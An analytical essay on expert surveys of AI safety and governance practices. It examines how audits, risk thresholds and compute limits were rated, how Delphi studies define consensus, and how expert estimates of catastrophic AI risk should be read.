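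Unlearning tries to delete a specific ability, such as pathogen design, from a trained model. About 8% of answers rated it "not feasible", but the other 92% may include some respondents who had no view on its feasibility. For any given risk, at least a quarter of respondents said they didn't know whether unlearning would work. In written comments, experts called the techniques too new and worried that users could recover the deleted abilities.

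The "not feasible" option covered only scientific and technical maturity, not cost, legal obstacles, or whether a company or regulator could find enough qualified people. One objection to data curation was that filtering takes a great deal of labour and might make models less capable, but a respondent could believe this and still consider the method technically ready. Some respondents may have used the option more loosely, since know-your-customer screening drew the most "not feasible" answers, at 9%, although banks have screened customers for decades. Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility, so their reasons remain mostly unknown.

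Few respondents dismissed any of the measures as beyond current science, and nobody dismissed advanced information security or transparent governance on those grounds.

### Ten out of twenty-seven

Each expert could choose only ten measures, so adding audits to a full list meant removing another measure. The choices are therefore better evidence of priority than the ratings. The average measure appeared on 37% of the lists.

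Third-party audits appeared on the most lists, 49 of 76 (64%). Incident reporting, whistleblower protections and pre-deployment risk assessments each appeared on 53% to 55%. Audits had only the third-highest average rating, so experts gave them more priority than the ratings alone would suggest. Safety drills appeared on only 16% of lists, even though nearly two thirds of respondents expected them to help against disruption of critical sectors. Many experts evidently considered drills useful but not essential.

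The prohibition of high-stakes applications rose furthest, from 24th of 27 by average rating to sixth by number of lists. Under this measure, a developer's terms of use forbid customers to use a model for specified dangerous purposes. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts considered it more effective alongside other measures, though they say the shift may reflect inconsistent answers to a long questionnaire. Alternatively, its supporters may have expected a large effect, which the agreement scale could not measure. Some experts wrote that they favoured measures that slow the introduction of powerful capabilities into society, and a prohibition does that. Information security also rose, from 21st to a four-way tie for tenth.

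The two measures on researcher access fell in the ranking. Advanced model access, which lets vetted outsiders fine-tune a model or inspect its internals, went from fourth to 14th. Basic access for vetted researchers, with protection against legal action by the company, went from sixth to 15th. Overlap with audits probably explains part of the drop. The survey's audits also included deep technical access, so an expert who had already chosen audits gained less from adding researcher access.

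AI safety specialists and the other experts differed sharply in their choices, which the totals for the whole sample do not show. Only two of the 29 safety specialists chose pre-development risk assessments, in which a company forecasts a model's capabilities and their dangers before training it. Of the other 47 experts, 24 chose them, more than chose incident reporting. In several comments, experts questioned whether anyone can forecast capabilities accurately, and safety specialists may have been more conscious of that problem. Staged deployment was more popular among safety specialists, chosen by 17 of them but only 14 of the others. Audits were the most common choice in both groups, though among the other 47 only one more expert chose them than chose whistleblower protections. The overall ranking below first place could have been quite different with more specialists in elections or discrimination.

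The forced choice also has weaknesses. An expert's last pick counts as much as one the expert considered indispensable. The limit of ten is arbitrary, and a limit of three might change the ranking. There are more than eight million ways to choose ten measures from 27, so respondents can't have compared combinations thoroughly. Many probably listed ten measures they liked individually, which would make the answers better evidence of priorities than of which measures work well together.

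### Reservations about audits and assessments

The written comments show that much of the support for the leading measures was conditional. One workshop participant said audits are "only powerful if acceptable risk is defined" and if a failed audit blocks release. Respondents to the main survey pointed out that auditors lacked standard methods for evaluating models and would need expertise and independence. Some doubted that audits could detect biases or risks that develop slowly, and thought audits alone were insufficient for complex, long-term problems.

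Several experts worried that the value of a pre-deployment risk assessment depends on who carries it out. A company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in finding it safe, and even an honest assessor can miss a danger that nobody has foreseen. Incident reporting attracted fewer objections, and experts compared it favourably with aviation's reporting systems. They wanted it to cover near misses and to give companies an incentive to report. One warned that the recipients might get more information than they could handle.

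Uuk and colleagues conclude from such comments that experts considered measures within a company's own control less effective unless someone independent oversaw them. The comments show this distrust of self-regulation much more clearly than the ratings, which support the conclusion only modestly. Two of the company-controlled measures, investment in safety and risk-focused governance, had the eighth and ninth highest average ratings, and governance structures appeared on nearly half of the lists.

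### "Assume the measure is well executed"

Telling respondents to assume that a measure is legally required, well executed and competently overseen brings their ratings closer to a judgement of the measure itself. Without that instruction, two experts who agreed about what an audit can find might rate audits differently because one trusted regulators and the other didn't. Assuming a legal requirement also means respondents don't have to consider competitive disadvantage, since every developer would bear the same burden.

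Some measures lose more of their effect than others when a company carries them out badly, and rankings made under the instruction to assume good execution don't reflect this. In a hypothetical example, a good audit cuts a risk by 40% and a poor one by 10%, while a good filter cuts it by 30% and a poor one by 25%. An expert who assumes good execution will rank audits first. But if good and poor execution are equally likely, filters rank first, with an average reduction of 27.5% against 25% for audits. The experts themselves said that audits depend on skilled, independent people and on methods that had not yet been standardized, so the instruction may partly explain why audits ranked ahead.

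The assumption could make other measures seem less necessary. Whistleblower protections are most valuable when a company hides problems and the authorities fail to notice. A respondent who imagines a diligent company and a competent regulator has less reason to want them, which makes their third place more striking. The instruction also blurs the line between internal and external measures, because a risk assessment supervised by a regulator is no longer the company's private judgement.

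It isn't clear how strictly respondents followed the instruction. Several wrote that a measure's effectiveness depended on significant "ifs", such as whether anyone verified it, and others repeatedly raised the question of who would carry it out. Someone who rated audits lower because companies might choose friendly auditors was answering a different question from someone who assumed a good auditor. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may have caused the survey to overestimate the practical effect of some measures, and they call for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes.

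In their 2026 risk Delphi, Saeri and colleagues made a less generous assumption, that mitigation efforts would be merely pragmatic and cost-effective. They compared this with a baseline in which organisations and governments added no further AI-specific safeguards, according to the announcement *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. The experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 risks in the baseline, and for five with mitigation. They thus expected even imperfect mitigation to help considerably, but weapons and cyberattacks were still among the five.

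## General principles and specific rules

Many of the experts' reservations in the 2024 mitigations survey concerned details that the rating question left out. A recommendation becomes more specific as it states who acts, when, by what measure and with what consequence. "AI systems should be safe and secure" specifies none of these. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar sentence as its example of a regulatory principle. Its example of a rule, which requires companies to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol, specifies the measure but not what happens after a bad result. The paper treats principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum, on which the best point can differ between requirements and change over time.

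### Words that leave the decision open

Most statements in the 2023 practices survey are closer to general principles than to specific rules. The questionnaire's opening definitions cover AGI, AGI labs, and safety and governance practices, but not "powerful", which appears in 15 of the 50 statements. The table shows three statements, with the words most open to interpretation in italics.

| What companies should do | Who decides | When | By what measure | With what consequence |
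|---|---|---|---|---|
| "establish *appropriate* safety restrictions for *powerful* models after deployment" | Open | After deployment | Open | Limits on users, uses or internet access, given only as examples |
| "pause the development process if *sufficiently dangerous* capabilities are detected" | Open | On detection, with no schedule for testing | Open | A pause of unknown length |
| "take *adequate* measures to tackle the risk of state-sponsored or industrial espionage" | Open | Open | Open | Open |

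Two companies could adopt the statement on pausing, which 47 of 51 respondents endorsed, and apply it very differently. At the first company, an outside evaluator tests the model every month during training and orders a halt if it gives a layperson noticeably more help with making a pathogen than a search engine does. Work on the model resumes only when a regulator agrees. At the second, the company's own staff test the model once, after training. If the chief executive, who decides alone, concludes that the model could enable an attack that kills thousands, the company stops work on it for two weeks and then resumes.

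No company could adopt both policies, because they give the final decision to different people. But two respondents could both have strongly agreed with the statement even if one thought the first policy was ruinous and the other thought the second was a sham.

Two other statements in the survey show how a detail can change the answers of the same 51 people. Forty-seven strongly agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, and none disagreed. Only 23 strongly agreed that companies should treat significant updates, such as additional fine-tuning, much like new models and repeat the assessment, and seven disagreed. The statement on updates would require slightly more than a repeat assessment, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that some supporters of risk assessments had a narrower duty in mind than others.

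Vague wording can also reduce support for a statement. Schuett and colleagues deliberately did not specify which "appropriate state actor" should register large training runs, and they speculate that uncertainty about this lowered support. They also think that abstract wording raised agreement overall. Both explanations can be true, but together they would let a reader attribute almost any score to vague wording. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show a general version of a practice to a randomly chosen half of the sample and a specific version to the other half.

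*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes climate scientists' partial remedy for vague language. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, ties its terms for uncertainty to numerical likelihood scales. "Powerful" and "adequate" had no such scale in 2023. When the panel's experts can't agree, their report may set out the competing interpretations instead of using wording that obscures the disagreement.

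### The thresholds survey

The survey on thresholds was more detailed than any earlier survey of AI governance experts described here. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's AI expert network and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and extended the deadline three times. Of those invited, 166 (43.8%) took part. They rated statements on the same five-point scale as in 2023. They could skip any statement and explain their answers in writing.

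The 98 statements came under 13 questions. Some covered the qualities, definition, role, justification and number of thresholds, who should set them, and who should contribute. The others covered the difficulties of setting thresholds, when to check for a breach, who should verify it, what should happen after one, which safeguards would be adequate, and how thresholds should change as AI improves.

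The questionnaire distinguished four main types of threshold. A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. A risk threshold is a level of probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold pairs a capability with the safeguards that would be adequate for it, so a company can respond to a dangerous capability by adding safeguards. A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

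A public consultation ran on the OECD's AI website from 26 July to 1 October, alongside the survey. Its 45 participants, at least three of whom also took the survey, answered six open questions. Two policy analysts sorted the answers into themes, so the results show how many participants raised each point. Participants who did not mention a point may still have agreed with it.

### From qualities to consequences

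The experts agreed most strongly on what makes a good threshold. The mean agreement score was 1.56, the highest in the survey, for making thresholds verifiable by outsiders, 1.47 for updating them periodically, 1.46 for making them enforceable by governments, and 1.42 for justifying them. The experts also agreed strongly (1.49) that a company should examine a system further before deployment if the system exceeds a risk threshold.

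These statements leave a lot open. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have read "enforceable" as a property of the threshold itself, and others as a call for new legal powers. They also say it is unclear what information outsiders would need to verify a breach. Another popular statement, with a mean of 1.41, was that companies should check for breaches at regular intervals, for example "every X months". The questionnaire didn't specify X, so people who wanted monthly checks could give the same answer as people who wanted checks every two years.

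The next table pairs general statements from the survey with narrower ones on the same subject.

| General statement | Mean | Narrower statement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds should have a justification | 1.42 | Cost-benefit analysis should be the basis for risk thresholds | 0.59 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 | There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
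| Different thresholds should play different roles and use different metrics | 1.13 | Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 | Exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 | Accredited third parties should verify breaches | 1.28 |
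| Red lines should determine whether development pauses | 0.93 | A company that crosses a red line should pause until it is no longer over the line | 1.27 |

In the first four pairs, agreement is much lower for the narrower statement. In the pair on deployment, experts wanted risk thresholds to inform the decision to release a system, but on average they were neutral on letting a threshold determine it. The statement's reason for avoiding a strict rule was that current risk estimates are unreliable, and participants strongly agreed elsewhere that reliable methods were lacking (1.23).

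Training compute drew the most disagreement of any subject, measured by standard deviation. Supporters value it because a company can calculate it before training starts and an outsider can check it. Critics point out that two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do and how people use them. In the consultation, 19 participants said compute is useful for selecting systems to evaluate before deployment, while 25 called it an imperfect proxy for risk. Only three thought compute thresholds were sufficient on their own, 26 wanted them to supplement other thresholds, and four strongly opposed using them.

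The survey results point to a similar compromise. Experts firmly agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risks are unacceptable (1.20), and moderately agreed that it could identify systems for further scrutiny (0.68). Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the rules should use compute as a first filter.

Support for pausing depended on the type of threshold and the wording of the statement. Using capability thresholds to determine whether development should pause scored only 0.50, with the second-highest standard deviation in the survey. A more detailed statement, that a company should pause if it exceeded the threshold and could not put adequate safeguards in place, scored 0.83. The equivalent statements about red lines scored 0.93 and 1.27. Here the more specific statements scored higher than the general ones, perhaps because experts could see when the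 pause would begin and end.

The high score for red lines is less impressive than it looks because a red line, by definition, marks an unacceptable capability, and someone who accepts that definition has little reason to oppose stopping there. The difficult choice is where to draw the line, and none of the 98 statements included a specific level of capability, probability of harm or amount of compute.

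Experts also did not settle on how to set thresholds. They scored expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) almost equally as bases for risk thresholds. They were neutral (−0.02) about inferring acceptable risk from the risks people take in daily life, such as driving. For capability thresholds, they favoured threat models (1.05), which describe how a capability could lead to harm, but they also agreed that many risks have no threat models that specialists accept (1.06).

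Experts also rejected a single compute threshold (−0.53) but gave little support to two or more (0.24). They were neutral about two tiers of risk threshold (0.02), one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risk, and gave limited support to more than two (0.50). Several wrote that the right number depended on the context.

Respondents were clearer about who should not set thresholds. They rejected leaving the task to companies alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, to governments alone (−0.42). Having governments set outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds within them scored −0.03. The most popular answer was a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08), but the statement did not specify how the panel would resolve disagreements.

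On specific questions, the experts seem to have been hesitant more often than firmly opposed, so calling them "divided" can mislead. The largest standard deviation in the later survey was 0.97, for the statement on defining thresholds by compute. Twelve of the 50 statements in the 2023 survey had a larger one, including open-sourcing at about 1.09. If the researchers calculated the figures in the same way, the experts in the later survey were not unusually far apart. Their answers to many specific questions were closer to the middle of the scale. About a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed that there should be more than two tiers of risk threshold, and 13.7% didn't know whether there should be at least two compute thresholds.

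### Private-sector participants and the rest

Responses also differed between sectors, which the averages don't show. Private-sector participants leaned slightly against using compute thresholds to identify systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), whereas the others favoured it (0.79). Both groups agreed that a company should notify an independent public body, such as the EU's AI Office, when a system exceeds a capability threshold, but private-sector support was much weaker (0.5 compared with 1.33).

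The two groups took opposite sides on separate thresholds for open models (−0.42 in the private sector versus 0.52). Private-sector participants were also less convinced that limitations of current model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (0.67 versus 1.45).

Self-interest could explain part of this, since companies would bear the burden of extra scrutiny and would have to report on themselves. Running evaluations might also make people more confident in them. In the 2023 survey, employees of AGI labs gave the statements higher scores on average than academics or people from civil society did. But their average score for notifying a state actor before deployment was 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics and 1.0 in civil society, though this difference was not statistically significant. Together, the two surveys suggest that industry support for safety practices is weaker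 when a practice involves a public authority.

The size of the sector gaps in the thresholds survey is uncertain. The researchers picked out the largest differences among 98 statements, which tends to exaggerate them. The groups were also small. All five reported private-sector means are multiples of 1/12, and the corresponding means for everyone else are multiples of 1/33. This suggests the survey compared at most 24 private-sector participants with 66 others, and perhaps only 12 with 33. The published confidence interval for one difference, −0.955, runs from −0.148 to −0.43 and so doesn't contain it. The first number is presumably a misprint for −1.48. "Private sector" is also much broader than "frontier AI developer". The participants who agreed to be named included people from Google and Microsoft, but also from IBM and the consultancy PwC.

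### Who stayed to the end

Between 158 and 161 people rated each statement under the first question, on the qualities of thresholds. The number fell to between 112 and 114 by the last question. The questions on tiers and on responses to a breach came in the second half of the survey, so fewer people answered them than rated the popular general statements at the start.

Not quite the same people answered the general and narrower statements, which complicates comparisons between them. If sceptics of thresholds were more likely to drop out, the later averages overstate support among the 166 who began. For example, the rise in support for pausing at a red line could partly reflect the loss of about 23 respondents between the two statements.

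Some participants objected to the survey's premises, and four thought the fixed answers were restrictive for people who disagreed with its assumptions or terms. The questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds are an appropriate tool, and the researchers concede that it may have implied that they are. Experts who would prefer to regulate by how companies use a system had few ways to say so outside the written comments.

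The published completion figures contain an error. According to the paper, 116 participants completed the survey and 55 did not, which adds up to 171, not 166. The gender and sector percentages match a group of 116, so probably 50 people, rather than 55, did not finish. The error does not affect the mean scores.

### A foundation, or silence about the details

The two surveys differ in too many other ways to show that specific questions reduce agreement. They had different samples, and the second took place more than a year after the first. Compute thresholds may also be more contentious than risk assessments at any level of detail. The later questionnaire also included rival options, such as one tier or several, which nobody could consistently endorse together, and this lowers the average however specific the options are. The pairs of statements within each survey are better evidence, although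 they are few and the researchers did not design them as a test.

*From Principles to Rules* recommends that lawmakers start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how companies apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles and make it clearer to companies what the law requires, but they adapt less well to new circumstances and can encourage a box-ticking attitude. Schuett and colleagues think the approach should probably become more rule-based over time. On this view, lawmakers can build on a list of practices that nearly all experts endorse before anyone has settled the details.

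The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and its proponents accept that more rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. The seven include the claims that many safety practices are still new, that developers are best placed to improve them, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

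Participants in the thresholds survey shared some of this outlook. They agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13), and strongly agreed that companies might downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). But they agreed only weakly that companies should be primarily responsible for finding and implementing adequate safeguards (0.48), and this statement was among the five that divided them most. Many evidently accepted that these problems exist but were unsure that companies should work out the solutions, even though the recommendation pairs company discretion with close supervision.

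The opposing view is that agreement on general principles gives no information about the specific choices that matter. A legislator who wants companies to pause at "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities must still decide how dangerous that is, and the endorsement of 47 experts does not show how many of them would accept the threshold chosen.

Proposals for international agreements show how much such answers can differ. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce these agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training runs above a compute limit. Scher's limit is 10²⁴ operations, Al Ramiah's is 10²⁵, and Miotti's and Aguirre's are both 10²⁷, a thousand times Scher's. Two of the four proposals would prohibit a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, while the other two would allow it subject to licensing or monitoring. Yet Scher, Al Ramiah, Miotti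 and Aguirre could all agree that governments should prohibit sufficiently large training runs.

The surveys support using general principles as a foundation for specific rules, but more for some practices than for others. The 2023 statement on third-party audits did not specify whether auditors needed accreditation. A year later, experts strongly supported verification by accredited third parties (mean 1.28), but supported a version that also allowed unaccredited ones much less strongly (0.46). A regulator can therefore build on the broad support for audits by requiring accreditation, with some confidence that experts would approve. Regulators have no comparable guidance on whether to bar the release of a system that exceeds a risk threshold, because the mean response on that question was exactly zero.

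## When ratings count as consensus, and what Delphi rounds add

A regulator who wants to rely on expert agreement has to decide how much agreement is enough. Researchers often call strong agreement "consensus", but they measure it in different ways, so the same ratings can count as consensus under one rule but not another.

### Competing rules

Under the simplest rule, a practice counts as consensus if more than half of the respondents agree with it. In the 2023 survey, 49 of 50 practices met this standard. Researchers who want a stricter rule set a higher cut-off, such as 75%, and then have to decide whether to count "I don't know" answers in the denominator.

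Other rules measure how close the experts' ratings are to each other, regardless of whether the experts agree with the statement. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is low when ratings cluster around their mean. It is zero if everyone strongly agrees, but also if everyone is neutral. Researchers can also count how many ratings are within one point of the median, the middle rating when all are put in order.

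A study with several rounds can also test whether ratings are stable, meaning that they have stopped changing between rounds. If they are, another round would probably add little. But ratings can also be stable when a panel is evenly split, so stability alone can't establish consensus.

Many researchers have been vague about what counts as consensus. *Defining consensus* (Diamond et al., 2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 aimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was a percentage of agreement, with a median cut-off of 75%. Researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus in 86 studies, but they had set a threshold in advance in only 42 of those. A researcher who picks the cut-off after seeing the ratings can set it low enough for the items they favor to pass.

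Under ACCORD, Gattrell and colleagues' 2024 guideline for reporting consensus studies in biomedicine, researchers should report how they defined consensus, why they chose that definition and how many people took part in each round. These recommendations would suit surveys of AI governance equally well, since none of them is specific to medicine.

### The 2023 ratings under different rules

In the 2026 risk Delphi, Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median. The 2023 survey had no such rule, but readers can apply one to its published answers.

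For staged deployment, 25 people strongly agreed, 22 somewhat agreed, two neither agreed nor disagreed, and two strongly disagreed. The middle answer of the 51 is the 26th, which is "somewhat agree". Answers within one point of it run from "neither" to "strongly agree":

(25 + 22 + 2) / 51 = 49/51 ≈ 96%

Staged deployment therefore passes, but the statement that companies should register large training runs with a state actor in advance narrowly fails. Of the 49 people who rated it, 44 (89.8%) were within one point of the median. If one of the five who disagreed had been neutral instead, the share would have been 91.8% and the statement would have counted as consensus.

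Oddly, the rule can also lower the measured consensus on a practice when support for it rises. The two neutral respondents count towards the consensus on staged deployment only because the median is "somewhat agree". If one more person had agreed strongly rather than somewhat, the median would have moved up to "strongly agree", the neutral answers would have fallen outside the range, and the share would have dropped to 92%.

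Saeri and colleagues also give three versions of their rule. In their methods section, the rule requires 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. In a supplement, the second threshold is more than 50%, and in the chart captions only the 90% requirement appears. Staged deployment has 43% of its answers on the median, so it passes only the version in the captions. The statement on pausing when a company detects dangerous capabilities had the same overall support, 47 of 51, but it passes all three versions because 38 of those 47 agreed strongly.

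The next table applies several measures to four practices from 2023, using the published counts.

| Practice | Agreed | Within one point of the median | On the median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 98% | 98% | 92% | 0.36 |
| External red teaming | 98% | 98% | 82% | 0.65 |
| Staged deployment | 92% | 96% | 43% | 0.89 |
| No open-sourcing without evidence of safety | 84% | 84% | 57% | 1.09 |

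All four pass a majority rule and an 80% cut-off. Open-sourcing fails a 90% cut-off, whether the researcher counts agreement or closeness to the median. But a larger share of respondents chose the median answer for open-sourcing than for staged deployment, because supporters of staged deployment split almost evenly between strong and moderate agreement.

For recommendations, the agreement rate is the easiest of these measures to interpret, especially when reported with the share of people who disagreed. The median rule is better suited to scales with no clear dividing point between "no" and "yes". Saeri and colleagues used it for ratings that run from "not at all vulnerable" to "extremely vulnerable".

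### How a Delphi study works

Before the first round, researchers choose a panel and draft the questions, ideally testing them on a few people. Panelists rate the items, see the group's anonymous ratings and reasons, and then keep or change their own ratings. The researchers repeat this for a planned number of rounds or until the ratings meet a stopping rule. In Diamond and colleagues' sample, 70 studies stopped after a set number of rounds, and consensus influenced the decision to stop in only 23.

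Feedback can correct misunderstandings and fill gaps in knowledge. A panelist who took "third-party audit" to mean an audit by a business partner may notice that everyone else is discussing independent inspectors. A lawyer may learn from an engineer's comment that a proposed test doesn't exist yet.

But further rounds can't repair a flawed questionnaire. Saeri and colleagues included harm to AI systems themselves among their 24 risks, although their scales covered only harm to people and institutions. Comments showed that some panelists assigned responsibility for harm to AI systems, and others for harm to humans. The researchers left these ratings out of the main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

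### Learning or conformity

Ratings in a Delphi study usually move closer together between rounds. Panelists may have learned from one another, but they may also have given in to the majority, or the people who disagreed may have dropped out.

Experiments support both Delphi and its critics. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies comparing Delphi groups with other ways of combining judgements. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They also beat ordinary group discussions in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. However, Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured methods.

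Cyphert and Gant (1971) tested whether feedback could mislead a panel that was rating goals for a school of education. They falsely reported a high group rating for a goal that panelists had rated low, and the panel then rated it above average. In *An evaluation of Delphi* (1991), Woudenberg concluded that consensus in Delphi studies comes mainly from pressure to conform to the group's reported answer.

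These findings are compatible. If the group's average is closer to the truth than most individual answers, people who move towards it become more accurate, even if they move only to fit in. This helps with questions that have a correct answer, as many of the experimental questions did. But whether companies should commission audits is partly a question of values, so no later measurement can show that a panel moved in the right direction.

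Dropout can produce convergence even if nobody changes their mind. If seven of ten panelists support a practice and two of the three opponents don't return for the second round, support rises from 70% to 88%. Rowe and Wright cite a study in which people with more extreme views were more likely to leave.

Researchers can separate these explanations by following the same people from round to round and comparing the first answers of those who left and those who stayed. They can also check whether panelists who changed their ratings mentioned arguments from the feedback.

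### The 2026 risk Delphi: panel and procedure

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts through email invitations, nominations by other experts, a public form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Nine worked at frontier AI companies and 102 at universities. For most questions, the experts rated only risks they considered within their expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

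The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank reviewed the study design but had no say in how they gathered, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. Two of the paper's co-authors list the bank as their affiliation.

The paper has 188 authors. Five formed the core research team, and many of the others were panelists who also reviewed the manuscript. Offering co-authorship probably helped keep people in a long study, but it gave panelists a stake in the paper's reception. The author list also doesn't amount to 188 further endorsements of the findings, since many of these people supplied the ratings.

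A language model wrote at least some of the summaries of comments that panelists saw in the later rounds. A summary that favoured one side could have swayed panelists who didn't read the full comments, although the researchers say they checked all such content.

Some panelists clearly read the feedback, because they argued with it. One dismissed other panelists' argument that bias comes from choices about data and training, and wanted to hold users more responsible than developers. Another countered that providers of computing infrastructure control which models and bias checks are available, and at what price. These panelists were not simply conforming to the feedback, but the published comments are a selection, so they don't show how common such resistance was.

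The questionnaires for the second and third rounds were prefilled with each panelist's earlier answers. This saved panelists from entering dozens of ratings again, but it also made keeping an answer easier than changing it. Unchanged ratings could therefore reflect inertia as well as conviction.

The paper presents the final ratings without comparing them with those from the first round. Its results therefore don't show how much the feedback reduced disagreement, or whether the 58 people who missed at least one round had unusual views. The researchers considered a consensus rule that accounted for stability, but decided it would be less transparent and harder to interpret. Their data are public, which may allow others to examine how the ratings changed.

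### Agreement about responsibility

The panel largely agreed on who should deal with AI risks. Panelists rated seven kinds of actor from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks, and their ratings met the consensus rule for most of the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received medians of 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received medians of 2 or 3, even though panelists considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

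This is the study's most direct finding about AI companies, but the term "responsible" combined an obligation to lead, the skills and resources to help, and a causal contribution to the harm. One panelist could have given developers a 5 because they create a risk, and another because only they know how to reduce it. Panelists could also call several actors "primarily responsible" for the same risk, so they did not have to choose between companies and governments.

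The ratings support placing duties on developers but don't show which duties. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards would work or which ones companies should adopt. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, nevertheless lists the need for rules and enforcement among the implications that "experts point" to. Some panelists argued for regulation in their comments, but the researchers inferred the general conclusion from the ratings.

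Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scales. When the median rating for an actor's vulnerability to a risk was 5, the panel reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% when it was 3. Experts may well find extreme cases easier to judge, but the consensus rule could also have contributed to the difference. If the median is 5, at least half of the panel must have chosen 5, so a requirement that more than half of the answers fall on the median is almost automatically met. If the median is 3, fewer than half may have chosen 3. If the researchers applied only the 90% condition, consensus would tend to be easier to reach at a median of 3, because three ratings are within one point of 3 and only two are within one point of 5.

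### Estimates of catastrophic harm

The panel's risk estimates were high. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity and the average probability that each would cause catastrophic harm by 2030.

| Risk | Without added safeguards | 95% confidence interval | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
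| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

Eighteen of the 24 risks were above 10% without added safeguards. Five stayed above 10% with the safeguards: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed above 5% with the safeguards.

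These figures cover more than mass death. Large financial losses or a global collapse of democracy would also count as catastrophic, and different panelists may have had different outcomes in mind. After pilot testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold from 10 billion to 100 billion dollars because existing estimates already put the annual losses from some AI-related harms above the lower amount. Saeri and colleagues use 10% to compare the risks, not as a natural dividing line, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. The interval for false information already includes values above and below 10%.

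The researchers applied no consensus rule to these estimates, because each panelist gave a probability for each of five levels of harm rather than a single rating. The claim that experts put 18 risks above 10% therefore describes averages, and many experts may have given much lower figures. The confidence intervals don't show how much the experts disagreed, since they measure only how precisely the study estimated the average.

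A rough calculation can recover the spread. The interval for dangerous capabilities is 9.5 points wide. Dividing this by 3.92, the usual width of a 95% interval in standard errors, gives a standard error of about 2.4 points. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in this risk rated it, the standard deviation between them was roughly:

2.4 × √120 ≈ 27 percentage points

With fewer raters it would be smaller, about 24 points for 95 people. Both figures are larger than the average of 21.5%. Since nobody could answer below zero, a minority with very high estimates probably pulled the average up. Saeri and colleagues also report that panelists disagreed sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and that three rounds revealed this disagreement but did not resolve it.

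Panelists also had different priorities. When they could each pick up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Concentration of power followed with 23.5%, and large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence with 22.1%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so even the most common concern was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. The choices were spread out partly because the list separated related risks. Someone worried about AI and public debate had to divide their choices between disinformation, false information and the loss of a shared reality.

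### Consensus among small groups

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a policy Delphi to study the future of European AI governance. This variant aims to map policy options and disagreements rather than bring a panel to a single answer. In 2024, they invited 203 people from academia, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both.

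The second questionnaire mostly asked new questions and referred only to general findings from the first. The study therefore lacked the main feature of a conventional Delphi study, which is that panelists see the full group ratings and then revise their own. The researchers chose this design to include more perspectives, but their results can't show whether discussion changed anyone's mind.

Ojanen and colleagues measure consensus by adding the percentages of respondents who chose two neighbouring points on a five-point scale. A total of at least 60% is low consensus, 70% medium and 80% high. On whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models in the next few years, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% were neutral. The total of 82% counts as high consensus, although half of that group didn't take a side. With 22 respondents, one fewer answer in those two categories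 would have reduced it to medium.

The panel was clearer about companies, with 80% disagreeing that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. However, only one person from industry took part in that round, and the statement combined three instruments that a respondent might judge differently. The experts also put more weight on enforcement than on the design of the law. Eighty-four percent considered sufficient resources for the authorities important for keeping the AI Act effective as technology changes, while 50% said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision.

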